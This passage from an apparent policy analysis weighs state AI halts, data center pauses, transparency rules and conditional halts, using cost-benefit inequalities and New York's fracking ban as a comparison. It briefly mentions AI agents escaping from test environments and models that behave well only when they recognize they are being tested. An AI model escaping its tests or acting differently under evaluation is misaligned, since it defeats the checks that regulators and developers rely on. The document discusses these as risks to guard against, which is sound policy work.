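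The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, an industry group, is more worried. Its *AI and California's Future* (2026) reports that California had 43% of the country's technology layoffs in 2025, about 73,500 jobs, while Texas expected to add more technology jobs than any other state. These figures are weak evidence that AI regulation is driving developers away, because they cover the whole technology sector and SB 53 did not take effect until 2026.

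This shows only that companies will put up with mild rules. SB 53 requires a developer to publish documents, while a cap on research could make it lose its lead over competitors. A company that wouldn't leave a state over SB 53's requirements might well do so to avoid a cap, or at least put its next research team in another state.

### Rules that companies adopt everywhere

Some companies follow a large state's rule everywhere. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect," after the state's car exhaust standards. Transparency rules spread particularly easily because a document posted online for one state is available in every state.

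AI companies don't always respond this way. When Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in 2023, the company blocked ChatGPT there for about a month, then restored it with clearer privacy notices and an age check. In 2024 Meta withheld some models from the European Union, citing unpredictable regulation, but released them elsewhere. OpenAI changed its product because the regulator's demands were manageable, while Meta decided it could do without European users of those models for a while.

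A halt in one state is much less likely than a testing rule to change what developers do elsewhere. Suppose a developer earns $4.8 billion a year in California and could meet the state's testing rule for $50 million. It would run the tests and sell the same model everywhere. If the state instead banned the sale of any new frontier model, the developer would do better to keep selling its old model in California and sell the new one in the other 49 states than to give up new models in every market.

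### Copying by other states

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that SB 53's approach has already spread to New York and Illinois. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts have a similar structure, according to CSIS, but neither had passed by June 2026.

Halts have spread much less. CSIS found that newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan left out the "kill switch" from California's vetoed SB 1047. The provision returned only after AI agents escaped from their tests in the summer. The escapes seem to have persuaded legislators more than the earlier bill had.

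The record on data center pauses is similar. In *Maine’s Near-Miss on Data Center Moratorium Is Wake-Up Call to Industry* (May 2026), the law firm McGuireWoods predicted that Maine's bill would become a template for other states despite the veto. New York's legislature passed a pause a month later, but it had already been considering one. New Hampshire's House voted a pause down, and bills in Oklahoma and South Dakota failed to advance. Oregon took a milder step, suspending one kind of property tax break for new data centers for a year.

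The 2027 sessions will be a better test of whether other states follow New York, because most legislatures had adjourned before it acted in July. Public opinion could help supporters of a pause. JLL reports that 79% of Americans support US leadership in AI but only 14% support data center development in their own community. According to Data Center Watch, candidates in several states have blamed election losses on their support for such projects. Local opposition can also stop projects without a statewide pause. In July, protests and lawsuits led a company to abandon a 2,100-acre project in Virginia, S&P Global reported.

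A halt would have more effect if other states copied it, because it would cover more capacity and leave developers fewer places to move their projects. Virginia, Texas and Pennsylvania have about half the planned capacity in the Reuters figures. If all three stopped construction, and we assume that half of their projects moved to other states, the country would lose about a quarter of its planned capacity. But these states have the most investment to lose, and Virginia's legislature has already rejected a pause.

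### Pressure on Congress

A state can also affect the whole country by pushing Congress to act. Carmakers wanted a single national exhaust standard rather than standards that varied by state, and in 1967 Congress overrode state standards but let California keep its own. AI developers have a similar reason to want one federal law, and the first draft of the Great American AI Act copied parts of SB 53.

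Congress shows signs of moving toward the states' position. In November 2026 Representative Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as setting a federal floor on AI legislation. If the bill's final text matches that description, the floor would replace the ceiling that the July version set in three areas. The revision also adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk.

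The summer's escapes and reports of rapid progress inside the AI companies probably influenced both Trahan's rewritten bill and California's report on shutdown orders and research caps. The report came out only one day before the rewritten bill, so Trahan's office could hardly have made the changes in response.

State action can also provoke Congress to take power away from the states. Republicans proposed the ten-year freeze in 2025 because they objected to state AI laws, and a strict halt in California would give them a stronger argument for trying again. Hashim and colleagues still think the states offer the best chance of fast, decisive action, because they expect Congress to struggle to pass anything within a few months. If they are right about the timing, a state halt might be useful even if Congress later replaced it, because it would be in force while Congress debated.

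## What a halt would give up, and how targeted rules compare

A state that halts AI development loses construction work, tax revenue, skilled jobs and influence over the companies that leave. If the halt also slows AI, people everywhere wait longer for new medicines, scientific results and productivity gains. Targeted rules cause much smaller losses, but they leave some dangers in place.

### Local and nationwide benefits

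Leakage reduces some of these losses more than others. If a company moves a $2 billion data center from New York to Ohio, New York loses all the building work and tax revenue to Ohio. Patients and scientists lose almost nothing, because the computers still run. But any danger from the computers is the same in Ohio, so the move makes nobody safer.

A halt therefore reduces the nationwide benefits and risks of AI only to the extent that it slows AI. In the earlier example of a small state whose pause permanently removes 0.4% of planned capacity, the country would lose very roughly 0.4% of the benefits it would lose in a complete national halt, and gain very roughly 0.4% of the safety. An opponent can't consistently argue both that such a pause is useless because companies will leave and that it will delay a cure for cancer.

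A halt can gain more safety for what it gives up if it targets work that is more dangerous than useful. *Data Centers* (Collyns, 2026) cites a Deloitte estimate that about two-thirds of AI computing goes to running finished models for users. A pause on data centers therefore mostly restricts the use of existing models, while a cap on research computing restricts the development of new ones. Collyns adds that companies can train models far away, where energy is cheap, but need to serve users from nearby to avoid delays. So training, the work that worries safety advocates most, is also the easiest to move out of a state that pauses data centers.

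California would lose more if an AI company left than New York would from losing a data center. If 5,000 researchers earning an average of $400,000 left, and California had been collecting 9% of their earnings in income tax, it would lose $180 million a year. The Legislative Analyst's Office warned that the proposed AI commission could reduce tax revenue in this way, though it was uncertain whether companies would respond. California would also find it harder to inspect developers that left or protect their whistleblowers, so a halt that drove them out could weaken the state's other safety rules.

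### What the data center boom adds to the economy

In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026), a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, ran the Federal Reserve's large economic model with and without the rise in data center spending since mid-2024. He estimated that by the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending had raised gross domestic product (GDP), the country's total output, by about 0.3%, or roughly $100 billion a year, and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage point. The effect on GDP rose to about 0.6% when he included the boom in AI stocks, which gives shareholders more money to spend.

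The effect is small mainly because companies import most of the equipment. Data center spending had risen 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but Furman assumed 75% of the extra money went to imports. If the boom ended and the stock gains disappeared, the model suggests growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter point the year after, which would hurt but would not be close to a recession.

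In *What If?*, Furman cautions that this model tends to show small effects, partly because its assumptions come from calmer times. His earlier figure, reported by Fortune (2025), sounded far larger. It attributed 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025 to information-processing equipment and software. But he said even then that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have made up for about half of its contribution to growth.

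A single state keeps even less of the money, because most of its data centers' chips and servers come from elsewhere. It keeps mainly building work, property tax and a few permanent jobs. A slower buildout may also help other buyers of memory chips and other inputs a little. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that data center demand had pushed up the prices of these inputs.

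### Productivity, science and medicine

Furman's estimate excludes any productivity gains from AI, which could eventually matter much more than the construction. Carollo and colleagues judge that AI has had only a small effect on national productivity so far, though they think large and lasting effects are likely. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure of productivity that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. That measure grew 0.07% in the year to early 2026.

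The economic case against a halt therefore depends mostly on forecasts. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?") (Feng, 2026) reports that Furman said in July that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. He expected productivity growth to rise from 1.5% a year to about 2.5%. If a halt delayed that faster growth by one year, output in each later year would be about 1% lower than without the halt, or about $340 billion a year at the economy's present size.

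A halt on new models would probably not delay all of that growth. Furman also said that businesses use only a small part of what existing models can do, and they could keep learning to use those models during a halt. A large enough pause on data centers would be worse for them, because they might not get the computing power they needed.

AI has also begun to speed up research. Carollo and colleagues' examples include the apparent resolution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and AlphaFold, a system that biologists use to study proteins. If better AI led to medical treatments that saved 50,000 people a year, a one-year delay would mean 50,000 more deaths, and a one-week delay about 1,000. The true figure is unknown, and clinical trials would still take years however quickly AI designed the drugs.

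### New York's fracking ban

New York has given up an industry before. In 2008 it halted hydraulic fracturing for natural gas, while Pennsylvania let companies drill into the same layer of rock, so economists could compare similar counties on either side of the border.

*The Economic Impact of Shale Gas Development* (Cosgrove, LaFave and colleagues, 2015) used data from 2001 to 2013 to estimate that drilling added about 308 jobs in mining and natural resources and 136 in construction to each heavily drilled Pennsylvania county. But it found no statistically significant effect on total jobs or wages, and some comparisons showed a loss of manufacturing jobs. Drilling seems to have shifted workers between industries more than it expanded the local economy.

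The Heritage Foundation, which favors gas development, published a much larger estimate. *Hydraulic Fracturing and Economic Outcomes* (Frei and Furchtgott-Roth, 2025) estimated that the ban had cost New York's border counties about $11,000 of GDP per resident. In the paper's 2022 data, GDP per resident was about $23,500 higher in the Pennsylvania counties than in the New York ones. Without mining and natural resources, it was about $1,000 higher in the New York counties, and jobs per resident were almost equal. The two studies can both be right because GDP counts gas where companies extract it, even if much of the profit goes to owners who live elsewhere.

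The losses were largest for landowners who had hoped for royalties. Boslett, Guilfoos and Lang (2015), in *Valuation of Expectations*, found that the moratorium cut the value of the most affected New York homes by about 23%. Ifft and Yu, in *The Impact of Energy Production on Farmland Markets*, estimated that farmland in the region lost about $1,400 an acre, or 40% of its value, for a total loss of more than $1 billion.

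Those prices reflected what buyers expected from drilling, and those expectations could have been wrong. An industry study had forecast up to 27,060 shale jobs in New York by 2020. IEEFA, an energy research group that supported the ban, compared that study with what happened in West Virginia, which allowed drilling. Gas production there exceeded the study's highest forecast, but the industry added only 2,640 direct jobs from 2008 to 2017, compared with the roughly 15,000 predicted. *The Housing Market Impacts of Shale Gas Development* (Muehlenbachs, Spiller and Timmins, 2014) also found that drilling caused large losses in value for nearby homes that relied on groundwater, a risk the ban spared New York's homeowners.

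Like gas wells, data centers require a lot of capital but few permanent workers, and their owners usually live elsewhere. The fracking studies therefore suggest that a pause would have little effect on a state's total employment but could cost particular landowners, builders and towns a lot. A data center pause is riskier for a state than a fracking ban because New York could still extract its gas after lifting the ban, but lifting a pause would not bring back a data center that a company had already built in Ohio.

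### When a halt is worth its cost

In its simplest form, the argument for a halt is an inequality. A halt is worth its cost if

Δ*p* × *L* > *B*

where Δ*p* is the reduction in the probability of a catastrophe, *L* is the loss that the catastrophe would cause, and *B* is the value of the benefits forgone.

For a state, leakage changes both sides. Let *r* be the fraction of the work that moves elsewhere, and *d* the reduction in probability if none of it moved. Let *H* be the benefits the home state loses and *N* the nationwide benefits that would be lost if none of the work moved. The halt is then worth its cost if

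(1 − *r*) × *d* × *L* > *H* + (1 − *r*) × *N*

Leakage, the movement of AI development to places without a halt, reduces the safety gain and the nationwide losses by the same proportion, but doesn't reduce the local losses. It can therefore turn a worthwhile halt into a harmful one, but not the reverse.

The table applies this to a one-year halt, and all its inputs are assumptions. The losses from a catastrophe equal about 15 and 6 years of US output, and the nationwide benefits equal about three to four and a half years of the $340 billion loss described above.

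| | Numbers that favor a halt | Numbers that oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in probability if no work moved (*d*) | 1 percentage point | 0.01 percentage points |
| Loss from a catastrophe (*L*) | $500 trillion | $200 trillion |
| Nationwide benefits (*N*) | $1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Local benefits (*H*) | $20 billion | $50 billion |
| Leakage (*r*) | 50% | 80% |
| **Value of the added safety** | **$2.5 trillion** | **$4 billion** |
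| **Benefits forgone** | **$520 billion** | **$350 billion** |

The two columns have opposite results because the reduction in probability differs. Swapping only that number lowers the safety benefit in the left column to $25 billion, so that halt is no longer worth its cost, and raises the benefit in the right column to $400 billion, so that halt becomes worth its cost. Swapping any other single number changes neither result. This is partly because the columns differ by a factor of 100 on the reduction in probability and by less than three on every other number, but real disagreements about AI are also much wider on the danger than on the economic gains. Economists argue over whether AI will add one point to growth or several, while estimates of the danger range from negligible to more likely than not.

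The benefit of a halt is the amount by which it would reduce the danger, not the size of the danger itself. The left column's figure of 1 percentage point assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe and a year's halt that would remove a tenth of it. The right column's figure of 0.01 percentage points assumes a 1% chance and a halt that would remove a hundredth of it. The effect depends on what people do with the extra year. It could even be negative, if less careful developers took the lead or if companies stockpiled chips and then advanced suddenly when the halt ended.

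The size of the loss matters more for someone who expects human extinction. US agencies value a statistical life at roughly $13 million, or about $4,400 trillion for 340 million Americans. Even a loss that large would raise the gain in the right column only to $88 billion, well below the $350 billion cost. But counting future generations as well can make the loss so large that almost any reduction in risk justifies a halt. Many people distrust that conclusion because it makes the decision depend entirely on a tiny probability that nobody can measure.

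### What transparency rules cost developers

Transparency rules cost so little that preventing a very small amount of harm would justify them. The American Enterprise Institute published an estimate that complying with the 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act would take each developer 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. At $200 an hour, that is about $210,000 to $560,000.

This evidence is weak because the estimate came from language models, not company accounts. For another California rule, AEI reported an official estimate of 120 hours in the first year, compared with 400 to 580 from two of the models. If the true cost of the RAISE Act were five times the higher estimate, a developer would still pay less than $3 million, or about 0.6% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*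 notes that matching thresholds may make a second state's law easier to follow.

Regulation costs states money too. According to a California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of SB 53, the state's Justice Department would have spent millions of dollars a year, probably in the low single digits. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that the proposed AI commission would have cost tens of millions a year, which companies would have paid through fees of up to 0.5% of their California revenue. A company with $4.8 billion in California revenue could have owed $24 million.

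Suppose transparency rules, including Illinois's audits, cost developers and states a total of $50 million a year, and a catastrophe would cost $200 trillion. The rules would be worth it if they reduced the probability of a catastrophe by one in 4 million. The halt in the right column would need to reduce it by about one in 570. Transparency rules could easily be worth their cost and still leave nearly all of the danger in place.

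### Harms that disclosure cannot prevent

A developer can publish alarming test results and then release the model anyway. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected organizations because it was so good at finding software flaws. CSIS points out that no authority could have forced the company to restrict access, and that another developer might have chosen differently. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have made developers hold back high-risk models, but legislators removed that requirement.

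Disclosure also does little about competition. Companies that publish careful accounts of their risks may still rush because their competitors are rushing. A published safety plan does not stop a thief from copying a model, and it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Officials also cannot use a report to prevent an accident that happens before they read it.

Disclosure gives officials facts they can use to write better rules. New York's yearly reports on incidents must include any changes to the law that regulators recommend, and regulators can share individual incident reports with the attorney general and other government bodies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

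### Comparing the measures

| | Data center pause | Cap on training or research | Conduct rule | Transparency rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk addressed | Strain on the grid and water; AI dangers only by slowing all AI work | New abilities arriving faster than people can test them | Known failures, such as escapes from tests or unsafe releases | Hidden risks and broken promises |
| Cost | Local jobs and taxes; less computing for users | Delayed research and products | Tests, audits and some late releases | Probably under $3 million a year per developer |
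| Leakage | High in most states | Lower in California, where researchers may refuse to move; high elsewhere | Low if developers need the state's staff or customers | Very low |
| Legal exposure | Low | High, especially for work in other states | Moderate | Fairly low in court, but Congress may override it |
| Information gained | Much about the grid, little about AI models | How developers use their computers | Test results and audit findings | Safety plans and incidents, as developers describe them |
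| Ease of reversal | Easy to lift, but lost projects may not return | Easy to lift, but lost staff and a lost lead may not return | Fairly easy if an agency can revise the tests | Easy, though published facts stay public |

Conduct rules look like the best compromise when officials know which failure they want to prevent. A rule requiring agents to stay off outside networks during testing would directly address the Hugging Face attack and let most research continue. A Yale Journal on Regulation article objects that state rules on training effectively bind the whole country. That is a good reason for states to agree on their tests, but it also explains why little AI development moves elsewhere to avoid such rules.

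A halt has one advantage over any targeted rule. Because it needs no list of dangers, it also delays failures that nobody has thought of. Whether that is worth hundreds of billions of dollars depends again on how much safer people can make AI in the time gained.

### Conditional halts

A state can combine these approaches by requiring disclosure and tests from every large developer and stopping work only when the results are bad. The proposed California commission would have worked partly in this way, because it could have delayed an expansion of a system's abilities. It would also have issued yearly certificates that it could modify or revoke, and it could have issued emergency orders if catastrophic harm was imminent.

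If a halt follows only a failed test, society gives up the benefits of new models only when there is a warning. Suppose one new model in 1,000 is dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous models but also raises a false alarm for 5% of the safe ones. Halting only the models that fail would keep 80% of the safety gain and stop about 5% of models. Under the assumptions that weigh against a halt, the cost would fall from $350 billion to about $18 billion, and the value of the added safety from $4 billion to about $3 billion. The halt would still cost more than the added safety is worth, but by far less.

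A halt triggered by a test result never starts if the model behaves well only because it recognizes that it is being tested. So a single test result should not be the only trigger. An escape from a test environment, a stolen model or a whistleblower's evidence could also lead to an independent examination, and a failed examination could lead to a halt.

A law's coverage can also depend on conditions. CSIS notes that the European Union's AI Office can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the computing threshold. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required California's attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers became dangerous, though only a new law could have extended the rules to them.

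Companies may hide bad news if reporting it can stop their work, which is a serious weakness. If a pause would cost a company $500 million, and the state would discover a concealed incident one time in five, the penalty for hiding the incident would have to exceed $2.5 billion to make reporting cheaper. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million. The proposed commission could have fined a company up to 20% of its California revenue, or $960 million for one earning $4.8 billion there, and some willful violations would have been felonies. A state could also shorten the pause for companies that report promptly, and rely on outside evaluators for the most important tests.

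The law also needs to specify when a halt ends. New York's fracking pause lasted more than six years before the state made it permanent. Like a final order under the FRONTIER Act, a conditional halt on AI could instead expire after 90 days unless officials made new findings. The developer could resume earlier if an independent evaluator confirmed that it had fixed the problem.
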